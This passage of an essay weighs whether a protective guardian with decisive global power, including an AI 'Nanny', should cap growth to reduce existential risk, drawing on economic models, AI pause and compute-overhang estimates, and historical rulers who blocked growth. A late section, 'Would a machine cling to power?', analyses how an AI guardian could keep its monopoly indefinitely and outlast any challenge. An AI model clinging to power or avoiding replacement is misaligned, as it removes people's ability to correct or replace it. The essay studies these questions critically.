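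A guardian with decisive power could enforce such a ban on everybody, so the last point matters less here. The case for antidotes is stronger, but it holds only if every danger has an antidote that arrives in time. A virus can circle the world in weeks, and even the Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the danger of superintelligence with the other risks people face while waiting for it. It estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower the risk from AI by about 1 percent and add only 0.0001 percent of natural risk. Delay still lowers total risk when nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics are included. The comparison leaves out engineered pandemics, whose risk Ord put at 1 in 30 over a century, or about 0.03 percent a year. Including them would probably not change the conclusion, but it depends on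 the 1 percent figure, which nobody has measured.

### Lingering among existing dangers

Stopping growth may leave people exposed to threats that more advanced technology would have removed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk, which comes from living with a technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing a new one. A nuclear arsenal creates state risk every year it exists, while the first test of a new weapon creates transition risk.

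State risk depends on how dangerous each level of technology is and how many years people spend there. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of development with a 0.2 percent risk of extinction each year. If this takes 100 years, the total risk is 18 percent. At half the speed it takes 200 years, and the risk rises to 33 percent. If a ceiling stops progress halfway through, the annual risk continues indefinitely and catastrophe is eventually certain.

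In this simple model, faster growth either makes long-run survival more likely or makes no difference. It makes no difference if advanced technology stays dangerous forever, because catastrophe is then certain however fast the economy grows.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a reason to expect the hazard to fall. In a fuller version of the model, a planner decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety. While people are poor, they value consumption too much to give any up, and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have a more valuable future to protect, so the planner spends more on safety and the hazard eventually falls. The economists call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

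In this model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if γ is above 1. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), extra consumption stays so attractive that the planner never cuts the hazard fast enough. A high γ therefore strengthens the case for a cap by making the extra consumption from growth less valuable, but weakens it by making growth more valuable as a route to safety.

In their illustration, γ is 1.5 and technology advances by 2 percent a year. The yearly hazard is about 0.1 percent today and peaks at just under 0.2 percent some 25 years from now. Humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely, and a sudden leap of ten years' progress would raise that by 0.7 points. The same assumptions give the effects of three caps:

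- A ten-year freeze starting today would lower the chance of survival by about 0.6 points.
- Halving growth permanently would double the time spent at every level of technology. If people spent as much on safety at each level as before, the chance of survival would fall to 42 percent (0.65²).
- A permanent ceiling would lower it to zero. So would a limit that let technology rise by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage.

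Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose several of these values to make the illustration clear, so the figures are not forecasts.

### Does the argument apply to a guardian?

Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, objected to an earlier version of the model because it treats safety policy as a collective decision by all of humanity. He considered this the paper's main problem, according to a comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. But governments compete, and each may prefer a dangerous weapon to falling behind. Growth could then pay for an arms race instead of safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy can reverse their conclusion.

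A guardian could stop the arms race and enforce safety rules everywhere, which would make the assumption more realistic. That favours a guardian that doesn't cap growth, because people would get richer and could spend the extra wealth on safety without racing one another.

But a guardian would make stagnation less dangerous. At today's hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a thousand years of stagnation carries a 63 percent risk of extinction. If the guardian removed nine-tenths of the hazard, that risk would fall to 10 percent. Stagnation might then be safer than continued growth, at least for a very long time. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* contains a version of the argument that if risk is low now but will rise to a very high peak, it might be better to stop growth before the rise.

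The effect of a cap also depends on how fast safety improves without growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve over time at the same rate however fast technology advances. In that case, accelerating technology can make a catastrophe certain when it might otherwise have been avoided. Treaties, professional habits and trust between governments may develop somewhat in this way, and if they do, a cap gives them time to catch up. But a new vaccine or a better method of checking AI systems is more likely to come from research that a broad cap would slow.

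### When slower progress is safer

Slowing down does not necessarily reduce transition risk. If a hundred experiments each carry a fixed chance of disaster, running them over 20 years is as dangerous as running them over ten. The total risk falls only if people never run some of the experiments.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly risk vary with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). When ζ is 1, speed does not affect the total transition risk. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the number of years, so the total risk doubles. A rate limit therefore reduces transition risk if ζ is above 1 and increases it if ζ is below 1.

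Once people have begun to spend on safety, going faster can reduce the total risk even if ζ is somewhat above 1, because more danger at any one time justifies stricter precautions. This is true of precautions that cover many experiments at once, such as testing sewage for new viruses, but not of equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". If faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), there is a limit to how fast it is safe to grow, but the safest rate is still above zero if living with existing technology carries any risk. Over an unlimited future, limiting the growth rate could therefore make humanity safer, but a permanent ceiling could do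 so only if existing technology posed no danger.

### What if all science stopped for a year?

Clancy, who valued a slightly faster year of progress at over a trillion dollars, has also studied whether the benefits of science outweigh its dangers. "The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks" (2023) focuses on biology and compares the normal course of science with a one-year pause in all of it. The pause leaves people poorer and less healthy than they would have been, but it also delays the knowledge that would let malicious people engineer pandemics, so the dangerous period starts later.

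Clancy estimates the benefits of science from historical trends and the dangers from a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose participants included specialists in each risk and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Science is strongly worthwhile, even after allowing for more frequent and deadlier pandemics, if we set aside the possibility that civilisation ends. Once we include that possibility, whether science is worthwhile depends on whose forecasts we believe and how much we value the distant future.

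The median superforecaster put the risk that engineered pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.01 percent, while the median specialist put it at 1 percent. At the lower figure, only someone who gives the distant future enormous weight should want to stop science, but a much smaller weight is enough at the higher one.

The tournament's median forecasts of extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1 percent among superforecasters and 6 percent among specialists, or about 0.013 and 0.08 percent a year. Both are below the yearly threshold of 0.16 percent given above for a 2 percent discount rate, so at that rate a permanent ceiling would not be worthwhile even if it removed every risk of extinction. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, the specialists' forecast is well above the threshold of 0.016 percent and the superforecasters' is just below it. The result therefore depends about as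 much on the discount rate as on the estimated risk.

Clancy's one-year pause on all science would add a safer year only if the dangerous period, once begun, lasted indefinitely. If better vaccines and detection would eventually end that period, the pause would delay its end as well as its start, and people would gain little or no safety. A ban on the most dangerous biological research could avoid this problem, because work on vaccines would continue.

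### What happens to unused compute

If governments ban the training of more powerful AI while factories keep making chips, developers will have far more computing power when the ban ends than when it began. This stockpile, called a compute overhang, may let them rush through stages of development that would otherwise have taken much longer.

In the November 2026 paper on risk ceilings, Gan considers a scenario covering the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk that humans irreversibly lose control, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples during a year-long pause. Research speed grows only with the square root of compute, so the laboratory resumes at twice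 its former pace.

In Gan's model, that faster restart makes people slightly safer. Even if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause, stopping for a year at the beginning lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4.7 points, because the early models are not very dangerous and the laboratory later spends less time with the dangerous ones. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because people spend the year living with a model that is already dangerous.

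This result assumes that the danger of advancing is proportional to speed, as when ζ is 1. Gan notes that if the danger grows faster than that, catching up after a pause could make people less safe. Such faster growth in danger seems quite plausible, because a laboratory moving twice as fast has half as long to notice a problem with one model before it builds the next.

But a laboratory does not have to use its extra compute to go faster. After a year's pause, it could keep to its original schedule using an eighth of its compute instead of half. In Gan's scenario, the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent if the laboratory gives capability researchers' compute to safety research for a year and then develops at the original pace. This result relies on an optimistic guess about how productive safety research is. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of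 compute raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with every dangerous model.

A guardian could prevent the stockpile from forming by limiting chip production as well as training, but that would make the cap more expensive. Algorithmic improvements could still accumulate unless the guardian restricted research too. When it lifts the cap, it should probably control the speed of the restart.

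More compute also makes it easier to cheat on a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a pause between two rival countries, one of them six months behind the other. The follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years of growth in compute. Each side therefore has less time to discover a violation and respond, and must pay for closer monitoring. In the main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. It would last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, and would not be worth starting if monitoring cost twice as much.

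These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, but a guardian that froze training while chips accumulated would face the same problem. It would need ever closer surveillance to maintain the same protection.

### Pauses that backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause in AI, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. A guardian with a complete monopoly would avoid some of them. Under a weaker authority, development might move to secret projects or less scrupulous countries. An exemption for national security might push AI into the military, where work would be less open and more focused on destructive uses. States might accuse each other of cheating and go to war. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered.

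Other items on the list would still apply to a guardian, and some would get worse. A long pause exposes people to the misuse of existing AI and to other dangers that better AI might have helped to control. An economic slump could make people see the world as a fight over a fixed supply of wealth, which would increase conflict. Poorly designed rules could block useful work without reducing the real danger. Enforcing the pause could require a system of control that pushes society towards totalitarianism, or the pause could become permanent.

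Bostrom thinks the safest kind of pause is one in which a leading company uses up some of its own lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. That limit also means it may achieve very little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and work at other companies continue during the delay.

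A worldwide cap could produce a much longer delay, because no competitor could carry on. But the estimate suggests that a month of restraint may delay the danger by less than a month. A cap that slows the economy much more than it slows dangerous research could sacrifice a lot of growth and remove hardly any risk.

### The dangers of enforcement

Any risk the cap creates has to be subtracted from the risk it removes. For example, if enforcement adds 0.05 points to the yearly risk of extinction, a permanent ceiling that forgoes 2 percent growth must remove 0.21 points of other risk instead of 0.16.

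Resistance to the guardian would depend on how much it forbids. A ban on engineering plagues frustrates very few people, but a ceiling on income gives billions of people a reason to hide wealth, smuggle chips and support anyone who promises to overthrow the guardian. The cap might therefore create some of the rivals the guardian fears.

The risk of war would be greatest before the guardian's monopoly was secure. A government that expected a cap on its national output would have a reason to build up its forces, or even attack, while it still could. A cap set at America's total output would require China, which has nuclear weapons, to stop growing at once. A guardian that could disarm every opponent without a fight would face much less danger, but it would have to judge its own strength correctly. A narrow treaty also carries some of this risk, since its members might have to uphold it by force.

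Mistakes would be more common under a broad cap because the guardian would have more to judge. Chips come from a couple of hundred factories, but wealth and useful knowledge are everywhere. If the guardian examined a million companies and laboratories each year and wrongly identified one in 10,000 as a threat, it would act against 100 innocent ones. Most of these errors would be local injustices, but an error about a nuclear-armed state could start the catastrophe the guardian exists to prevent. In 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A guardian that acted automatically might have no person to catch such an error.

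The guardian, or whoever controls it, could also abuse its power. *AI acceleration* describes what Ord calls a "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. Such a regime could last indefinitely and destroy humanity's potential almost as completely as extinction would. A guardian could become a tyrant without a cap too, so the cap is responsible only for the additional danger, but that could be considerable. The guardian would have to watch far more of ordinary life to limit wealth and research than to find weapons. The cap would also prevent anyone from growing strong enough to remove the guardian.

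Letting other powers grow is dangerous if the guardian is good, but it could allow them to overthrow a bad one. Suppose the guardian has a 0.1 percent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyrant that stronger rivals could have overthrown, and that we consider this as bad as extinction. A permanent cap that forgoes 2 percent growth would then have to remove 0.26 percentage points of other risk every year to break even.

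## Would a monopoly ever lift its own cap?

The harm from a growth cap depends heavily on how long it lasts, and under a protective monopoly the guardian decides when it ends. The guardian could lose its monopoly by lifting the cap too early, while other people bear nearly all the harm if it waits too long. Even a well-meaning guardian might therefore keep deciding that it is prudent to wait another decade.

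### Why rulers block growth

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, ask why some rulers have kept their own countries poor. Richer subjects pay more tax, so a ruler sure of staying in power would welcome new technology. But new technology can also enrich rival groups or bring discontented workers together in cities, and a ruler who loses power collects no taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect. The people who gain could in principle pay the ruler to accept the change, but a ruler who had lost power could not make them keep paying.

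In their model, the ruler chooses in each period whether to allow an innovation that multiplies output by a, at no cost. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler. The incumbent has an advantage over challengers, m, which is s times larger if the ruler blocks the innovation, because nothing has disturbed the existing order. The ruler's chance of keeping power is:

- **½ + m** after allowing the innovation
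- **½ + sm − (a − 1)** after blocking it

Both chances must stay between 0 and 1. The term (a − 1) reflects that citizens are more willing to remove a ruler who denies them the extra output. The ruler's future revenue is proportional to output, so it pays to allow the innovation if a times the first chance is at least as large as the second.

Suppose the innovation would raise output by 10 percent and s is 2. The formulas then give:

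| Incumbent's advantage (m) | Chance of keeping power after allowing | After blocking | Better choice for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | Allow |
| 0.1 | 60% | 60% | Allow |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | Block |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | Allow |

A weak ruler has to deliver growth to survive, and a completely secure ruler loses nothing by allowing it. The ruler in the third row is safe only while nothing changes, and would rather give up the extra revenue from growth than accept a 20 percent risk of losing everything.

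A guardian with decisive power belongs in the third row if growth could break its monopoly. If it were secure enough to belong in the last row, it would not need a cap. A minimal guardian would also gain less from growth than an ordinary ruler, because it would collect little tax. If it cared only about keeping its monopoly, it would block any innovation that made losing it more likely, however much everyone else would gain.

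Acemoglu and Robinson also find that foreign threats make rulers less likely to block growth, because a backward country is easier to invade. A worldwide guardian faces no foreign threat. In their basic model, a country whose rulers block innovation advances only when a ruler is replaced, because each new ruler begins by innovating. If nobody can replace the guardian, the world can't advance that way either.

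### Railways and revolution

The Habsburg emperor Francis I, who ruled Austria until 1835, opposed large factories because he feared that industrial workers would spread revolutionary ideas. He refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Austria's first steam line opened only after his death, and the government did not promote industry vigorously until after the revolution of 1848.

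In Russia, Tsar Nicholas I and his officials had similar fears. During his reign, from 1825 to 1855, Russia built far fewer railways than western Europe, though more than the single line Acemoglu and Robinson count. A short line out of St Petersburg opened in 1837, and a much longer one to Moscow, which Nicholas had ordered, opened in 1851. After Russia lost the Crimean War, his successor, Alexander II, freed the serfs, reformed the courts and built railways on a large scale. Industry did bring unrest, which culminated in the revolution of 1905, so the earlier fears were reasonable from the tsar's point of view.

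British landowners did not resist industry in this way. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the landowners felt secure, partly because the House of Lords protected their interests, and that their power declined slowly enough for them to keep control for about a century. Prussian landowners became more welcoming to industry after the 1850s, when they formed an alliance with industrialists.

These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. Nobody measured how secure each ruler felt, so it is easy to decide afterwards that those who blocked industry must have been moderately insecure. Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretations "necessarily speculative".

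The timing also raises a doubt. They cite an index of industrial output per person on which Britain in 1900 scores 100. Between 1860 and 1913, Germany rose from 15 to 85, Austria-Hungary from 11 to 32, and Russia from 8 to 20. Most of the gap therefore opened after the Austrian and Russian governments had stopped resisting industry. Their earlier resistance may have done lasting damage, or other causes, such as poor schooling and the late survival of serfdom, may have mattered more.

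### Two centuries of a closed Japan

Japan is a longer test. From the 1630s, the Tokugawa shogunate, a military government, banned Japanese people from traveling abroad. The Dutch were the only Europeans it allowed to trade, and only at Nagasaki. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret this as an effort to keep the regime in power after a long period of civil war.

The shogunate ended these restrictions under Western military pressure, not because it had concluded that foreign contact was safe. American warships arrived in 1853, and in 1858 the shogunate signed treaties that required it to allow trade by 4 July 1859 and capped its tariffs at 5 percent, according to the website Microeconomic Insights. The Meiji government replaced the shogunate in 1868 and set about modernising the country.

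Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues (2018), in *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874*, estimate how fast income per person grew:

| Period | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1721 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1721–1804 | 23% | 0.25% |
| 1804–1846 | 9% | 0.21% |
| 1846–1874 | 12% | 0.40% |

Growth roughly doubled in the period when Japan opened its ports, and Bassino and colleagues think foreign trade was the most likely stimulus for its industry and services. But if growth had stayed at 0.21 percent after 1846, income in 1874 would have been only about 5 percent lower than they estimate. That difference is within their typical margin of error for this era, which is 10 percent either way.

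Older figures that Acemoglu and Robinson use imply that growth later rose to about 1.4 percent a year between 1870 and 1913. The true rate was probably lower, because Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu (2026), in *How did Japan catch‐up with the West?*, find that Japan was already more than a third richer in 1874 than such figures had suggested. They also find that Japan began to catch up with Britain only after 1890, three decades after the ports opened, and with the United States only after the First World War. This delay suggests that a cap may continue to harm an economy long after it ends.

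Trade itself brought Japan a fairly modest gain. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, Bernhofen and Brown (2005) use records of prices, imports and exports to estimate how much more income Japan would have needed in the early 1850s to buy what trade would have let it consume. Their estimate is no more than 8 or 9 percent of output, while an earlier one was as high as 65 percent. They deliberately studied the years before Japan imported foreign production methods, so their figure excludes gains from new technology. If better technology raised output by 1 percent a year, it would add as much as trade did in about nine years, and then keep adding more.

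We can't tell from the Japanese case how much the restrictions slowed growth. The economy kept growing under them. In the first period in the table, income per person barely rose, but the population grew from 17 million to 31 million. Rural industry later expanded. Between 1600 and 1850, income per person rose by more than a third in Japan while it fell in China and India. Japan's income per person did drop from 62 percent of Britain's in 1600 to 24 percent in 1874, but most of the world fell behind Britain in those years, whether or not it was open to trade. The Meiji government also changed so much else that nobody can credit the later growth to open ports alone.

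The case is more informative about how long restrictions can last. The government kept its own for over two centuries and gave them up only when stronger outsiders arrived.

### What corrects a bad policy

Bostrom notes that when one state stagnates, its people may leave, other states may overtake or invade it, and foreign inventions and examples may eventually reach it. Japan's shogunate could forbid its subjects to leave, but it could not stop foreign navies from improving. Western science also reached Japan through Dutch books, and the Meiji government later adopted foreign machinery and modelled its constitution on Prussia's.

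A worldwide growth cap would remove all of these correctives at once, and nobody would know what they were missing. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control let it prevent every internal challenge.

He also suggests, as a partial remedy, that a good singleton could deliberately maintain different societies within its territory. One might have high taxes and another low ones, and people could move between them. This would expose many kinds of bad policy, but it would not show what is lost by capping growth unless some society could grow beyond the cap, which is what the guardian fears.

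The guardian might be able to exempt a region of a few million people from the cap, since the region's total output would stay far below that of a serious rival. Everyone else could then see whether its people lived longer or invented anything dangerous. The guardian would have to limit migration and investment, or the region would soon stop being small. It would also have to watch for inventions that gave a few million people decisive power. If one such invention is enough to end the monopoly, even a small exemption is too risky.

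### Would a machine cling to power?

These lessons come from human rulers, and a machine might behave differently. Goertzel argues that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general. A machine built to pursue certain goals has no obvious reason to become greedy or replace those goals with selfish ones. He also doubts that it would seek power simply because other AI systems might. In his view, that argument applies to systems competing with rough equals, and the AI Nanny would have no rough equals to compete with.

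This answers the worry about greed, but the replacement effect doesn't depend on greed. Acemoglu and Robinson's ruler blocks growth because he would be worse off without power. A machine whose goal is to prevent catastrophes would also be worse off if it lost power, because it could no longer prevent them. It could keep the cap forever, without any change in its character, because some danger always remained.

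One advantage of a machine over a human ruler is that its designers could make it indifferent to its own survival once certain conditions were met, so nobody would have to compensate it for stepping down. But a machine need not die, so one with fixed goals could outlive every generation that disagreed with it. Austria and Russia, by contrast, both changed course after an emperor's death, although the changes also took a revolution in Austria and a lost war in Russia.

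Much therefore depends on whether the designers get the goals right. Goertzel acknowledges that there is no perfect way to specify them. He would also give the Nanny the goal of being open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its other goals, but he concedes that it might misunderstand this one too. He would add a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance. If most people came to oppose the cap, that inhibition would conflict with the Nanny's duty to suppress technologies that threaten its work, and he does not say which should take priority.

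### A limit that moves with the evidence

A cap can change over time without being abolished. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator that revises the limit as it learns about a technology. The technology may be good or bad for society, and nobody can scale it back down once it has grown. People learn about it both by scaling it up (learning by doing) and as time passes (learning by waiting).

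For example, suppose a technology has a 60 percent chance of being worth 100 units and a 40 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. A year's delay reduces the benefits by 5 percent. The options compare as follows:

- **Deploy everything now:** the expected value is 20.
- **Wait a year, if waiting will reveal the truth:** the expected value is 57, because people deploy the technology only if it is good.
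- **Deploy a tenth now, if only use will reveal the truth:** the expected value is 53.3, because people add the rest a year later only if it is good.
- **Never deploy it:** the value is zero.

If people can learn only by doing, a complete freeze never produces the evidence that could end it.

In the model, a firm develops the technology and may know more about it than the regulator does. The firm also wants to expand it further than is best for society, because the firm captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it ran the project itself, given what it knows, and sets the limit there. The firm is free to stay below the limit but can't exceed it. New evidence determines whether and how far the limit rises.

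Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however keen it is to expand. No rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by running the project itself, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The adaptive limit always does at least as well as the regulator would have done alone. If the firm chooses to go more slowly than the limit, it must have learned something that makes caution worthwhile. Since the firm is keener to expand than society is, anything that persuades it to hold back is also good enough reason for society.

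The paper also proves that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive limit is the only rule with that guarantee that a regulator would keep to without being bound. Under other rules, the firm might change its behaviour to influence later rules. The regulator might also rule out some possibilities that had justified the original policy, or find after further scaling that it no longer wants to carry out its plan. For instance, a regulator that had taxed growth below the limit could sometimes do better later by changing those taxes. The adaptive limit avoids these problems because the regulator always sets it at the level it would want given the latest evidence.

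This is a good argument for revising caps rather than fixing them in advance. But Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set and enforce the limit, and several of their assumptions fail if the regulator is also the monopolist.

The most important assumption is that the regulator wants what is best for society. A guardian that also wants to keep its monopoly would set a lower limit. It would still have no reason to abandon its preferred rule, so a limit that never rises could be as stable as one that rises with the evidence.

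They also assume that the firm is a separate party, so the regulator can learn something from its caution. If the guardian develops the most advanced technology itself, it learns nothing from its own restraint. It may also know far more than outsiders, who then cannot tell whether the evidence justifies the limit.

The third problem is that the guardian may fear a different kind of danger from the one in the model. In the model, the limit rises when evidence shows that a technology is good. But a guardian might cap growth because wealth makes rivals strong, and evidence that a new battery is safe would not change that. An adaptive cap might never rise unless some evidence could persuade the guardian that a strong rival was harmless.

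### Expiry dates and outside reviews

With an expiry date, whoever wants to keep the cap has to act to renew it. In ordinary politics, this often makes little difference. Britain brought back its income tax in 1842 for three years. The tax still formally expires every April, and Parliament keeps renewing it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and when that ended its members made it permanent.

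Small differences in the chance of renewal can greatly change how long a cap lasts. Suppose a cap expires every ten years unless the guardian renews it. If the chance of renewal is 90 percent each time, the cap lasts 100 years on average and has a 12 percent chance of lasting more than 200. If the chance is 99 percent, it lasts 1,000 years on average and has an 82 percent chance of lasting more than 200. The earlier comparison of extinction and permanent stagnation suggests that even a 6 percent chance of permanence can outweigh a large gain in safety.

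An expiry date also needs somebody to enforce it. When a law lapses, courts stop applying it, and officials who keep enforcing it can face punishment. A singleton, by definition, has nobody above it and cannot be forced by outsiders to lift the cap, so the expiry date would only be the guardian's promise to lift it.

The power to end the cap could instead lie inside the singleton. Bostrom points out that a singleton need not be monolithic and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. Voters harmed by a cap have a good reason to lift it. One body could operate the guardian's weapons and surveillance while an elected assembly controlled the cap, which would lapse unless the assembly renewed it. This would work only as long as the armed body obeyed the assembly. A machine built to obey might be more reliable than an army, but people would have only one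 chance to test that before it held a monopoly.

Outside review is weaker, since reviewers can recommend but not compel. They could still make it harder for the guardian to hide the costs of the cap, and their findings would matter if the guardian wanted to listen to them. But they would have trouble judging the benefits. A century without a catastrophe could mean that the cap was working or that it had never been necessary. Reviewers would also depend on the guardian for information about the rivals and weapons it claimed to be suppressing. If the guardian allowed small trials above the cap, reviewers would have better evidence.

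### Handing over power

A fixed handover, such as the AI Nanny's 200-year limit, goes further than lifting the cap, because the guardian has to leave. This matters if growth would break the monopoly, because the world must then be safe without the guardian before the cap can end.

Goertzel expects people to spend the intervening years on research under the Nanny's protection, so that a more intelligent AI can take over. But that successor has to be built and tested before the handover, when it is still the kind of technology the Nanny must suppress. A strict cap could leave the world with no successor by the deadline. The Nanny would then have to stay in power past the deadline or hand over to something untested. The designers could allow supervised research on a successor from the start, but this would mean exempting some of the most dangerous work there is from the cap.

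A handover might also just replace one monopoly with another. The new guardian would have the same reasons as the old one to keep a cap, unless its designers had solved the problem by then.

The guardian would give up less at each step if it raised the cap gradually. British landowners gave up power through a series of reforms, none of which ended their influence at once. A guardian with a large lead could allow its rivals some growth and remain far stronger. But if the guardian itself didn't grow stronger, each increase would shrink its lead further, and it would have more reason to refuse each one than the last. If its strength grew as fast as its rivals', it could keep raising the cap without having to choose between other people's growth and its monopoly.
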